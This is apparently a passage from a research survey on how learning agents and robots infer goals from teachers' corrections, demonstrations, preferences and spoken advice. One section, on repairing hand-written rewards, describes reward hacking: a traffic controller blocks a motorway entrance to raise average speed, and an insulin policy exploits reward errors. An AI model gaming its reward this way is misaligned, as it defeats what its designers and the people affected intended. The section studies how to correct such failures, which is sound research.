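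Innes and Lascarides ran the coffee-robot task for 1,000 steps with teacher tolerances of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The most tolerant teacher typically never mentioned that the robot could fetch an umbrella. The robot learned to deliver coffee but got wet when it rained, which hardly affected its total reward. In the factory task, which has 14 variables and 14 actions, tolerance made a larger difference to how quickly the learner discovered new factors and improved, because the teacher had more left to reveal.

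Every teacher in these three papers was a program that calculated the learner's losses exactly. A human teacher would have to estimate them by eye. Innes and colleagues note that replacing the program with a person would require combining their method with systems that understand natural language. The experiments show that the method works when the teacher follows the rules, but not how closely a person would follow them.

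### Letting the teacher judge what the learner could discover alone

A teacher who watches only for losses may interrupt a learner that was about to correct itself. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, addressed this by having the learner report how much reward it expects before each attempt. The teacher demonstrates the task only if the report is too low:

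U < V − ε · (k − 1)/k

Here U is the reward the learner expects, V is what the teacher's own policy would earn, and ε is the shortfall the teacher accepts. The number k, which is at least 2, sets how accurate the learner's estimates must be.

Suppose the neighbour's policy earns 48, with ε = 4 and k = 2, so the threshold is 46. A farmer who believes that unsprayed crops never fail expects 50. The neighbour stays silent, because a few spoiled harvests will correct this belief. A farmer who wrongly believes that fungicide is useless expects only 42 and will see no reason to try it, so the neighbour demonstrates.

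A learner corrects its optimistic errors by trying things, but its pessimistic errors stop it from trying. In the extreme case of a combination lock with n switches, a learner might need 2ⁿ attempts to open it, while a teacher can show the combination once. Walsh and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations depends on how often the learner undervalues a policy, not on everything it has to learn. Their result requires the teacher to know what the teacher's own policy earns, and the learner to report truthfully what it expects to earn. The learner must also already have the relevant concepts, since a farmer who has never heard of fungicide can't undervalue it.

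A teacher may instead have a fixed budget of advice, as in *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), where one program advises another. The teacher then has to save remarks for when they matter most. In the barley example, the right advice is worth 15 in a hot season to a farmer who wouldn't have sprayed, and 5 in a cool season to a farmer who would have. A neighbour with one remark left should wait for a hot season. Innes and Lascarides point out that methods of this kind assume the learner can understand the advice without any new concepts. A remark that introduces temperature is useful in every later season, so its value is harder to estimate in advance.

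### Letting the learner hand over the decision

When a mistake can't be undone, a learner needs advice before it acts. If one treatment would poison the field permanently, for example, correcting the farmer afterwards is useless. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls such a state a trap. Suppose that one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 every round and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. Without advice, a learner that doesn't know which is which can't find out safely, so no learning rule does well in both cases.

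In each round, Kosoy's learner either acts itself or delegates to the teacher, and then sees what the teacher did and what happened. It already knows the reward function but not how its actions affect the world. It keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the teacher, picks one at random according to their probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the teacher might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it; otherwise it delegates.

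Let H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so that H is roughly how many rounds ahead the learner cares about. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

- total reward lost: H^(3/4)
- number of delegations: H^(1/4)

If the horizon H becomes sixteen times as long, the bound on delegations only doubles, so the share of rounds in which the learner needs the teacher shrinks as the horizon grows. But both bounds contain a factor of at least N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With a thousand hypotheses, this factor alone exceeds 30,000, and the bounds are informative only for extremely long horizons.

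The teacher only has to choose the best action with some small minimum probability in every situation, but must never enter a trap. The learner's list must also include a correct description of both the world and the teacher's behaviour.

An earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covers a learner that doesn't know the reward function either. The teacher knows both the reward and the world, so each delegation also gives evidence about the goal. The essay proves that the learner can obtain nearly all the achievable reward as H grows, if one of its hypotheses is true and the teacher is reliable enough. Reliability is measured by a rationality coefficient λ, which describes how closely a person's choices follow their reward function, and λ must grow faster than H^(2/3).

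In a comment on the essay, a reader explains where this condition comes from, with losses measured as fractions of the total reward. The learner delegates whenever acting alone would lose more than about H^(−1/3)/λ, so its own actions lose up to H^(2/3)/λ over H rounds. It delegates at most about H^(2/3) times, and an imperfect teacher loses about 1/λ each time, for another H^(2/3)/λ. Both losses shrink to zero only if λ grows faster than H^(2/3). This condition is easier to meet than it looks, because one poor choice loses a smaller fraction of the total reward when the future is long. If each reward depends only on the latest action and observation, a teacher meets the condition by consistently, though imperfectly, favouring the better immediate reward. The essay still describes its assumptions about the teacher as unrealistically strong.

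### Counting the corrections

A learner can also limit how often a teacher must correct it over a series of tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person whose general preferences stay the same while the tasks change. A self-driving car might be given a reward for parking, for example, but not be told that its owner also dislikes boxing in other cars. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the teacher demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise the teacher does nothing.

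For a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, Amin and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations is at most of the order

d² · log(d/ε)

even if an adversary picks the tasks. Their learner keeps a region of possible weights and acts on the weights at its centre. Each demonstration rules out roughly half of the region, and the learner encloses what remains in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. The volume shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time, so the process can't go on forever. Doubling the number of features somewhat more than quadruples the bound, while halving ε adds comparatively little.

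The learner needs far fewer demonstrations if it can design the tasks itself. It can give each state a known task reward and let the teacher either stay there or move to a reference state worth 0. If the teacher stays, the hidden reward and the task reward add up to at least 0. The learner then adjusts the task reward and asks again, halving the range of possible values each time. Each task tests every state at once, so seven tasks are enough to find hidden rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01.

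Both results require a teacher who demonstrates the best policy without error. When the learner doesn't choose the tasks, the teacher must also check every proposed policy and recognise when its shortfall exceeds ε. As with β, the learner may stay slightly wrong indefinitely. The bound on the number of demonstrations also depends on a fixed list of features. If the learner discovered a new feature partway through, its region of possible weights would gain a dimension, and the bound would no longer hold. This helps explain why it is harder to prove a numerical bound for a learner that starts out unaware.

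### Accepting advice that is only somewhat better

Many teachers can suggest an improvement without knowing the best action. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, built a model around this weaker kind of help. In each round the learner offers something, such as a ranked list of search results, and the user responds with a version that is usually better. The learner never sees a numerical reward. Their assumption about the user is

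U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α · [U(y*) − U(y)] − ξ

where y is what the learner offered, ȳ is the user's version, y* is the best possible version, and U is how much each is worth to the user. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user supplies, and ξ allows for mistakes. In the barley example, never spraying earns 42 and the best policy earns 48. A neighbour who recommends spraying every year, which earns 45, supplies half of the possible improvement, so α = 0.5.

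The learning rule is simple. The learner describes each option by its features, subtracts the features of its own offer from those of the user's version, and adds the difference to its current weights. After T rounds, the average loss is at most

(average ξ)/α + 2B‖w*‖/(α√T)

where B is the greatest possible length of a feature vector and ‖w*‖ is the length of the vector of true weights. The second term shrinks as advice accumulates, but halving it takes four times as many rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that no learner can improve on this rate in general, even if the user always supplies the best answer.

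More advice doesn't remove the first term of the bound. If the teacher's mistakes average 0.1 and α is 0.5, the bound never falls below 0.2. The guarantee therefore still holds when the teacher makes mistakes, but the guaranteed result gets worse in proportion to them.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked their assumption against data from people. Sixteen students had each used Google to answer ten questions, and some had unknowingly received results in a worse order than normal. From each student's clicks, they built an improved ranking by moving the clicked results to the top. Five assessors rated the relevance of the results, and by their ratings the new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can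 supply useful corrections without extra effort. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) extends the approach to learning which features matter as well as their weights, which brings it closer to the barley farmer's problem.

### Weighing a question against the teacher's effort

The learner's questions also take up the teacher's time. The barley learner limits them by asking only when it can't otherwise repair its model. *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning* (Rubavičius, 2025), an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, instead deducts points for each question. A simulated learner has to point out objects such as "the two starry green cubes" without knowing what the words mean. It can guess or first ask the teacher for help. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A question loses 0.1 for each object the teacher has to point at and 0.1 for each descriptive word the teacher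 has to interpret. Asking to see the two starry green cubes therefore loses 0.5, and asking "is this a green object?" loses 0.2.

If asking subtracts 0.5 from the reward but guarantees success, the learner ends with 0.5. Guessing with probability p of being right gives 2p − 1 on average, so asking is better when the learner is less than 75% sure.

The learner in the thesis uses a less far-sighted rule, because calculating the effect of every answer on later decisions would be too slow. It scores each option as

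θ₁ · (expected information gained) + θ₂ · (expected immediate reward)

and chooses the highest. Training set θ₁ to 0.2 and θ₂ to 1.5 for the most successful learner. A question costing 0.5 therefore starts with a penalty of 0.75, which the information it brings has to outweigh.

Like the robot that had to find the granny smith apples, that learner used the implications of phrases such as "the two". In a typical conversation, it asked the question with the larger penalty, got the task right and finished with a reward of 0.5. A learner that ignored such implications asked two questions with smaller penalties, guessed wrongly and finished with −1.4. Rubavičius found that, over the whole experiment, using the implications both to choose questions and to interpret answers earned significantly more reward than the alternatives.

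The question with the smallest penalty was therefore not the best use of the teacher's time, at least with these penalties. Rubavičius chose the penalty of 0.1 by hand, and a simulated teacher answered the questions, so the experiment can't show how many questions a busy person would tolerate.

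## How can a learner infer a reward it never observes?

The barley farmer receives a numerical reward with each harvest, but a robot that carries coffee across a desk does not. If the robot passes over a laptop without spilling anything, its only sign that the teacher objects is that the teacher pushes its arm aside. The robot has to infer from that push which reward function would have led the teacher to push.

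### A correction as a choice

When a teacher corrects the robot, they also choose not to leave it alone. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* turns this observation into a formula for how likely a teacher is to choose option c if their reward function is R:

P(c | R) = exp(λ · R(c)) / Σ exp(λ · R(c′))

R(c) is the reward for the behaviour that follows from option c, and c′ runs over all the options the teacher had. The teacher chooses at random when the rationality coefficient λ is 0 and almost always chooses the best option when λ is large. Jeon, Milli and Dragan justify the exponential form by showing that it assumes as little as possible about a person whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed average amount. A larger shortfall means a smaller λ.

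The learner starts with a probability for each reward function it considers, and updates it after each choice by Bayes' rule:

P(R | c) ∝ P(c | R) · P(R)

Suppose the coffee robot considers two hypotheses. The teacher may value only a short path, which has a prior probability of 0.8, or they may also want to protect the laptop. They can push the arm onto a detour or leave it alone. The detour changes the reward by −1 under the first hypothesis and by +2 under the second. With λ = 1, one push has this effect:

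| | Short path only | Also protects the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the push | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Change in reward from the detour | −1 | +2 |
| Chance that the teacher pushes | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Prior × chance of a push | 0.215 | 0.176 |
| Probability after the push | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The short-path hypothesis is still more probable, but the robot should already take the detour because its expected gain is 0.45 × 2 − 0.55 × 1 = 0.35, up from −0.4 before the push. A learner that acted only on its most probable hypothesis would keep crossing the laptop until a second push raised the probability of the laptop hypothesis to 0.73.

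The result depends heavily on λ. With λ = 0.1, the push raises the probability of the laptop hypothesis only from 0.20 to 0.22, but with λ = 5 the probability rises to 0.97. If the learner assumes a perfectly rational teacher, each choice becomes a strict inequality like those Larian and colleagues used, and a single accidental push could permanently rule out the true reward function.

The learner can also draw evidence from the teacher's silence. If the teacher watches the robot cross the laptop and does nothing, the same calculation lowers the probability of the laptop hypothesis from 0.20 to 0.04. This is correct only if the teacher had the option of pushing. A teacher who was looking at their phone made no choice, and one who tolerates small losses before speaking, like the barley farmer's neighbour, reveals much less by staying silent. The learner usually has to guess which options the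 teacher considered, and a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong reward, a risk that Jeon, Milli and Dragan acknowledge.

### Learning from a push

A real robot arm can follow infinitely many paths, so it can't compare every option for every possible reward function. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the calculation enough for a robot to learn during a task. It builds on two papers that Bajcsy and colleagues published in 2017 and 2018.

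The most common kind of controller for robots that work near people gives way when somebody pushes the arm, then returns to the original path. The robot of Losey and colleagues changes its plan instead:

1. It plans the best path under its current feature weights w.
2. When the teacher pushes, it bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed. It treats the bent path as the one the teacher would have preferred.
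3. It compares the feature totals Φ of the two paths and adjusts its weights.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

The adjustment in the third step is

w ← w + α · [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

where α sets how far one push moves the weights. This is essentially the rule that Shivaswamy and Joachims used for search results. Losey and colleagues derive it from the noisy-choice model, mainly by keeping a single best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible set of weights. The shortcut loses little. In a simulation small enough for a fuller calculation, the robot's normalised loss compared with the best path was 0.62 with the shortcut and 0.55 without it.

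Learning reward weights, rather than just a new path, lets the robot use what it learned from one push in places it has not reached yet. If the teacher pushes it away from one obstacle, it also plans to stay further from the next.

But people rarely change only what they mean to. A teacher who pushes a cup down towards the table may also tilt it. Suppose the push changes closeness to the table by 0.4 and tilt by 0.1, on scales from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, the rule adds 0.2 to the weight on closeness, as intended, but also adds 0.05 to the weight on tilt, so the robot starts to prefer a tilted cup. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a second version that updates only the weight on the feature that changed most.

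With a simulated teacher who pushed perfectly, the two versions behaved identically. When the simulated teacher tended to accidentally pull the arm towards their own body, the robot that updated every feature needed corrections in an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one feature. The robot that updated every feature had learned that the teacher wanted the cup close to them, and the teacher had to undo this.

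Losey and colleagues also ran two studies with people and a seven-joint robot arm. In the first, ten people pushed the arm to correct it when it tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. When the robot learned from the pushes, people used significantly less force and spent less time correcting it, and its behaviour was closer to the goal. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for a robot that gave way and then returned to its old path, but they didn't find it more predictable. Because the other robot couldn't learn at all, the study is good evidence for learning from pushes but does little to show which learning rule is best.

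The second study tested both rules with twelve participants. When the cup's height and angle were both wrong, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, the robot that updated one feature at a time ended with a better cup angle but a worse height. The height may have been worse because this robot learns nothing about height from a push that was meant to change the height but changed the angle more. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction and people felt they had less to undo, but the force they applied and the time they spent did not differ significantly. Participants knew how each version worked, which may have affected how they pushed.

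In both studies, the researchers chose the goal and showed participants the path the robot should take, so they could measure the robot's errors exactly. But the studies don't show how consistently people correct a robot towards their own preferences.

Both rules treat every push as separate evidence. In the laptop example, the second push raised the probability from 0.45 to 0.73 because the learner assumed it was a fresh choice. If the teacher was only finishing a movement they had begun with the first push, the learner has counted one opinion twice. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) instead interprets the pushes together, and assumes that the teacher weighs an immediate improvement against the robot's performance later in the task. In its experiments, people conveyed their goals better to a robot that used this method than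 to one that treated pushes separately or one that waited to learn from the final path.

### What corrections leave undetermined

Even a long series of perfect corrections can't determine the scale of the reward function. In the noisy-choice formula, λ and R appear only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving λ leaves the probabilities unchanged. A teacher who pushes 88% of the time might care a lot about the laptop and choose somewhat carelessly, or care half as much and choose more carefully, with λ twice as large. Adding the same amount to every option's reward also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the added amount cancels out.

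The learner can still find the best path without knowing the reward's scale, since the ranking of paths is the same at any scale. But it can't compare the reward with anything measured in other units, such as the effort of answering a question. A tolerance of β = 4 would also have no meaning without the scale. Researchers often fix the scale by convention. For example, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) sets the length of the weight vector to one.

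Corrections also provide no information about a feature that is the same in every option. In a small grid world from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a robot crosses a room with a rug on its way to a goal. A push away from the rug is evidence that the rug matters, but it doesn't help the learner estimate the value of reaching the goal, because the robot gets there whichever way the teacher pushes. Two features that always change together cause a similar problem. If every push away from the laptop also moves the cup away from the teacher, the learner can't tell which distance matters until the laptop and the teacher are in different places.

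The most serious gap arises when the learner doesn't represent a feature the teacher cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot because she wants it further from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but her push also happens to bring its arm closer to the table. The robot infers that she wants it near the table and moves closer to it for the rest of the task.

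Keeping a probability for every hypothesis does not protect the robot from this mistake, because Bayes' rule divides the probability among the hypotheses the robot has, and those probabilities add up to one even if every hypothesis is wrong.

### Noticing that no hypothesis explains a correction

The solution proposed by Bobu and colleagues starts from the idea that people don't waste effort. If the woman had wanted the arm closer to the table, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot can therefore compare her push, u, with the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount. From the difference it estimates her rationality coefficient:

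λ̂ = k / [2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of independent directions in which she can push, and ‖u‖ is the strength of the push.

Suppose the robot moves in a flat plane, so k = 2, and its reward function has only two features, path length and height. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared strength of 10, compared with 9 for a push of 3 units straight down, so λ̂ = 1. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways has a squared strength of 25, so λ̂ = 0.06. Judged only by its effect on height, the second push looks almost random, which suggests that it was about something else.

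The robot compares λ̂ with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, and estimates the probability that the new push was about a feature the robot represents. It updates its weights as usual if this probability is close to one, and leaves them almost unchanged if it is close to zero.

To collect those earlier pushes, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature being corrected. When it didn't, the estimates clustered near zero, but the pushes still changed the features in the model enough to mislead the robot. But the estimates for features in the model varied widely, so a clumsy correction of one of them can look like a skilful correction of a feature the model lacks.

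They then tested the whole method with another twelve people. When people corrected a feature that the robot lacked, the cautious robot stayed significantly closer to the intended behaviour than one that learned from every push. When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference, so the caution did little harm. People noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but did not rate it significantly better at completing or understanding the task. This makes sense, because the robot had avoided learning something false but had not learned what they wanted.

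The 2020 paper gives a more general version of the test, in which the learner keeps a joint probability for the reward function and λ. Suppose the coffee robot thinks λ is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The teacher pushes the cup away from their face, which lowers the reward by 1 under both the short-path and the laptop hypotheses. The chance of such a push is 0.27 under either hypothesis if λ = 1, and 0.5 if λ = 0. The probability that λ = 0, meaning that the robot's hypotheses don't explain the pushes, rises to 0.65 after one push and to 0.87 after three. The short-path hypothesis remains four times as probable as the laptop hypothesis, because the pushes are equally likely under both.

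The barley learner detects a missing factor as soon as it gets two different rewards for the same harvest, because those rewards contradict each other. A learner that allows for mistakes can treat any single push as a mistake, so evidence of a missing factor builds up only over several pushes.

Adding more features doesn't remove the problem. Bobu and colleagues point out that a learner with a rich hypothesis space can usually find weights that explain one correction well enough, even if the teacher meant something quite different. It may take many varied corrections to reveal that no single set of weights fits them all. The joint calculation was also too slow to run while a person was pushing the robot, so the robot in the user study used the simpler estimate.

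Neither version identifies the missing feature. The barley learner would ask its teacher, who could name the feature, but this robot can only stop drawing conclusions.

### Asking about what the teaching left unclear

Sometimes the learner represents the right feature, but the teacher hasn't shown how much it matters. A person guiding a robot's arm may concentrate so hard on keeping a mug upright that they pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether they didn't care about the distance or were distracted.

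*Robots That Know What to Ask* attributes this to the same kind of ambiguity that affects the scale of the reward. It gives each feature i its own rationality coefficient λᵢ, which measures how carefully the teacher attended to it, and only the product λᵢ · wᵢ affects the demonstrations. The teacher therefore behaves the same way whether a feature has zero weight or the teacher paid no attention to it.

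The proposed robot first uses a language model to remove features that are unlikely to matter for the task. It then looks for features that vary unusually widely across the demonstrations, compared with simulated demonstrations where the features the teacher was optimising are known. The robot tells the teacher which feature is unclear and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from all the demonstrations together, it relies on the first set for the features that were already clear and on the new set for the one it named.

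The twelve people in the mug study described earlier gave these extra demonstrations. When the robot had named the unclear feature, the true reward of the paths it preferred rose by 2.1% of the range between the worst and best test paths. The reward fell by 1.8% of that range when people got no guidance, and by 1.6% when they had first watched the robot's own attempt.

The improvement came largely from knowing what each demonstration was about. When the robot gave all demonstrations equal weight, the result fell by 0.017, even after it had named the feature. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But people did respond to the request. They mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, and their demonstrations varied more in the other features. Those who had watched the robot's attempt often misidentified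 what it had failed to understand.

More demonstrations may be hard work for a teacher who has already struggled to show everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot produce two paths and ask which is better. Before it asks anything, it changes what it believes about the weights:

- For features that the demonstrations made clear, it keeps its estimate.
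- For features they left unclear, it discards its estimate and treats a wide range of weights as equally likely.
- For features that seem irrelevant, it assumes a weight close to zero.

The learner then chooses the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Since nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the unclear features, the two paths tend to differ in those features. A learner that kept its old estimates would have to use its first questions to correct them.

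In simulations of two tasks, each with ten initial demonstrations, this robot recovered 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest advantage in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. These gains matter most when the teacher will answer only a few questions.

Merker and colleagues also asked twelve people to compare simulated paths. Each person answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the revised beliefs and with or without a sentence naming the feature to focus on. The revised beliefs and the sentence each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload, although people did not significantly prefer it.

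When people are told to focus on one feature, their answers can show that it matters without showing how much it matters compared with the others. In simulations where only one feature was unclear, the robot's performance first improved and then declined as it asked more questions. The length of the weight vector could not exceed one, so as the robot increased the weight on that feature, it had to reduce the others. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but have not tested this.

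Both user studies also told the robot which features were unclear. They show that people can help once those features are identified, but the evidence that the robot can identify them itself comes from simulations. In the simulations, the robot sometimes mistook a clear feature for an unclear one. It then discarded a good estimate and did worse until the answers it received had supplied a new one.

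### Repairing a reward that someone wrote by hand

A learner may also start from a hand-written reward function that is partly wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a traffic controller rewarded for the average speed of the cars on a motorway. The controller learns to block the entrance with its self-driving cars so that nobody can join and slow the traffic down. The written reward is sensible in most situations, so the teacher only needs to correct it in a few.

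Their method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction g:

R(s, a, s′) = R_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where s is the current situation, a the action and s′ the situation that follows. At first g is zero. The learner trains a policy on the current reward, then shows the teacher pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human drivers. The teacher says which run is better, the learner adjusts g, and the cycle repeats.

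A preference doesn't determine how g should change. Suppose the written reward gives 90 to a run that blocks the entrance and 70 to an ordinary run, and the teacher prefers the ordinary one. The learner could either lower the first reward or raise the second by more than 20. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make it favour lowering the first, because written rewards usually go wrong by overvaluing behaviour the designer didn't foresee. Raising the second would also reward whatever mistakes the reference policy makes. Where the written reward already agrees with the teacher, the method keeps g close to zero. It relaxes both biases over time in case they are wrong.

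The method eventually matched or outperformed every alternative in four simulated tasks: traffic control, lockdown policy in a pandemic, insulin dosing, and a small grid world where the learner waters tomatoes. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing the written one. After only two rounds of repair, the method was already well ahead in every task except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. The policies it produced also outperformed the reference policies, so the teacher doesn't need a good example to compare against.

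In the insulin task, training a policy on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair eventually made its performance worse, presumably because the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward that no comparison had exposed.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that, for a version that explores more widely, the average loss per round over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the total reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it doesn't cover the simpler version used in the experiments. In every experiment, a program generated the preferences by applying the noisy-choice model to the true reward. The results, from three runs per task, therefore show how well the method works when that model is correct, but not how well it works with people's actual judgements.

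The correction g is a neural network, so nobody has to list its features in advance. In the pandemic task, the written reward left out the political cost of lockdowns, but the method could compensate because that cost depends on things the learner observes. It could not correct for a factor missing from the learner's description of the situation. If blocking the entrance were harmful only when an ambulance was waiting there, and the learner could not represent ambulances, g would have to give the same correction whether or not one was waiting.

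## How is advice in ordinary language turned into a goal?

The barley learner and its teacher share a formal language, but people say things like "no, do it gently". Before a robot wiping a table can learn from that remark, it has to work out which movements count as gentle, what it did wrong, and whether the remark applies only to this spill, to all crumbs, or to all wiping.

A robot can use the meaning of a piece of advice to work out which movement it refers to, and vice versa. If the robot already has a definition of "gently", it can check whether its last stroke was too rough. If it has instead identified that stroke as the mistake, it has an example of a movement that isn't gentle.

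### Learning a rule and its words together

Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, used this dependence to teach a simulated learner to build towers from ten coloured blocks, according to rules it hasn't been given. The learner receives each block's colour as three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue light, but it has no colour words and no boundaries between colours. When it makes a mistake, a simulated teacher says something like "No, put red blocks on blue blocks."

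That sentence could express either of two rules:

- **Red rule:** every red block must sit on a blue block.
- **Blue rule:** every blue block must have a red block on top of it.

The red rule allows a green block to sit on a blue one, but the blue rule does not. In speech, emphasis might show which rule the teacher means, but speech recognisers don't capture emphasis reliably, and linguists disagree about how to interpret it. Appelgren and Lascarides paired a stress on "red" with the red rule in 2019, but their *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback* (2020) paired it with the blue rule.

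The learner instead assumes that the correction explains what was wrong with its last action. The teacher also points. They point at the tower if its top two blocks break a rule, or at a block on the table if the last action has left that block with nowhere to go. For example, a green block on the last free blue block takes the place that a red block needed. Each combination of rule and gesture fits only certain colours:

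| Teacher points at | If the learner broke the red rule | If the learner broke the blue rule |
|---|---|---|
| The tower | The top block is red and the one below is not blue | The top block is not red and the one below is blue |
| A block on the table | The top block is not red, the one below is blue, and the block on the table is red | The top block is red, the one below is not blue, and the block on the table is blue |

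Suppose the learner is 80% sure that the top block is red and 30% sure that the one below is blue. The teacher points at the tower. If both rules were equally likely beforehand, the learner compares

red rule: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

blue rule: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The learner discards the other colour combinations, because the correction would make no sense with them. The probability of the red rule is then 0.56/0.62, or about 90%. The learner is also 90% sure that the top block is red, and 10% sure that the one below is blue. It saves the top block's colour as an example of "red", with a weight of 0.9, and will recognise red a little better next time.

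A learner that knows neither word finds both rules equally likely. It then asks a question such as "is the top block red?", and from either answer it can work out the rule and the colours of both blocks. In the 2020 version, it asks whenever no rule has a probability above 70%.

Corrections also teach words differently from instructions. If a teacher gives the instruction "put this on a blue block", there is a blue block in view, but if they give the correction "no, that should be a blue block", the block they mean is *not* blue. A learner that treated every word as a description of what it saw would learn the wrong meanings for colour words.

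Appelgren and Lascarides compared the 2019 learner with one that used only the word "no" and the teacher's pointing, on four sets of rules with fifty towers for each. The learner that used whole sentences made fewer mistakes on all four sets, and by the end almost none on most of them. The other learner got down to almost no mistakes only when there was a single rule, and even then it had built up 25 rules about nameless colours such as "C15". Understanding the sentences helped most when three rules all mentioned red. It helped much less when the rules had no colour in common, because learning the colours was the slowest part of the task.

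*Coherence, Symbol Grounding and Interactive Task Learning* (2019) added two more sources of evidence. The teacher corrects every mistake immediately, so silence means that the last action broke no rule. Learning from silence significantly reduced mistakes.

The teacher could also say "no, that is wrong for the same reason", which means that both mistakes broke the same rule. If the teacher only repeated "put red blocks on blue blocks", the learner couldn't rule out having broken the red rule once and the blue rule once. The phrase significantly reduced mistakes when the learner had three rules to find, but helped less consistently when there were two.

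These results depend on the teacher being a program that never makes mistakes, an assumption that Appelgren and Lascarides (2021) later dropped in *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*. The learner also knew in advance what form the rules could take and only had to fill in the colours. The barley learner starts without even knowing what kinds of factor might matter.

### Corrections that leave out the reason

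People often don't say what prompted a correction. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to wipe marker off a table quickly and firmly, but wipe up almonds slowly and gently so that they don't scatter. The teacher might say "no, wipe almonds gently", or only "no, do it gently".

Even the complete sentence leaves the cause of the mistake unclear. In a shorter version of the paper, Appelgren and Lascarides list three possible causes: the robot didn't recognise the almonds, didn't know the rule about them, or wrongly thought its movement was gentle.

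In the abstract version of the task used for testing, the learner sees a coloured shape and chooses the speed, energy and direction of a movement. It recognises shapes but not colours. It knows that "gently" concerns energy, but not which energies are gentle. If the shape is a red square and the teacher says "no, do it quickly", the advice could apply to red squares, to everything red, or to all squares.

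The learner counts the evidence for and against each rule and takes the share in favour as the rule's probability. Suppose each rule starts with one count for and one against. The correction raises all three to 2/3. The learner then moves slowly for a red heart and the teacher says "yes", which lowers "everything red" to 2/4. When the learner moves slowly for a blue square, another "yes" lowers "all squares" to 2/4. "Red squares" stays at 2/3 and becomes the most probable rule. In the actual method, the learner adds fractions instead of whole counts when it isn't sure of a colour.

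A "yes" also helps the learner understand the word "gently". The correction "no, do it gently" gives the learner an example of an action that is not gentle, and a "yes" gives it an example of a gentle one if it is already confident that a rule requires gentleness.

The learners made these average numbers of mistakes in 100 situations:

| What the learner used | Every correction named the context | About half left it out |
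|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random movements) | 16 | 31 |
| Only "yes" and "no" | 10 | 16 |
| Everything except examples of what is not gentle, quick and so on | 10 | 22 |
| Everything except "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| Everything | 5 | 11 |

In the experiment that left out the context, random movements also failed about twice as often, so its rules were harder to satisfy by chance. The last row therefore doesn't show that leaving out the context doubles the number of mistakes. Comparisons within each column are more informative, although each average comes from only five trials.

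The learner also can't learn a colour word that the teacher never uses, so in the experiment the teacher named each relevant colour in at least some corrections.

### Praise, better actions and descriptions as evidence about reward

A tower either obeys a rule or breaks it, but a reward function needs numbers. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, obtain them by treating each remark as a rough measurement of the reward:

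s = f · w + noise

Here s is how positive or negative the remark sounds, f lists the features it is about, and w contains the unknown weights. The learner must first decide what the remark refers to:

| Remark | Where the features come from |
|---|---|
| "Good job" | What the learner just did |
| "Top left would have been better" | The action that the teacher names |
| "Yellow is bad" | The feature that the teacher names |

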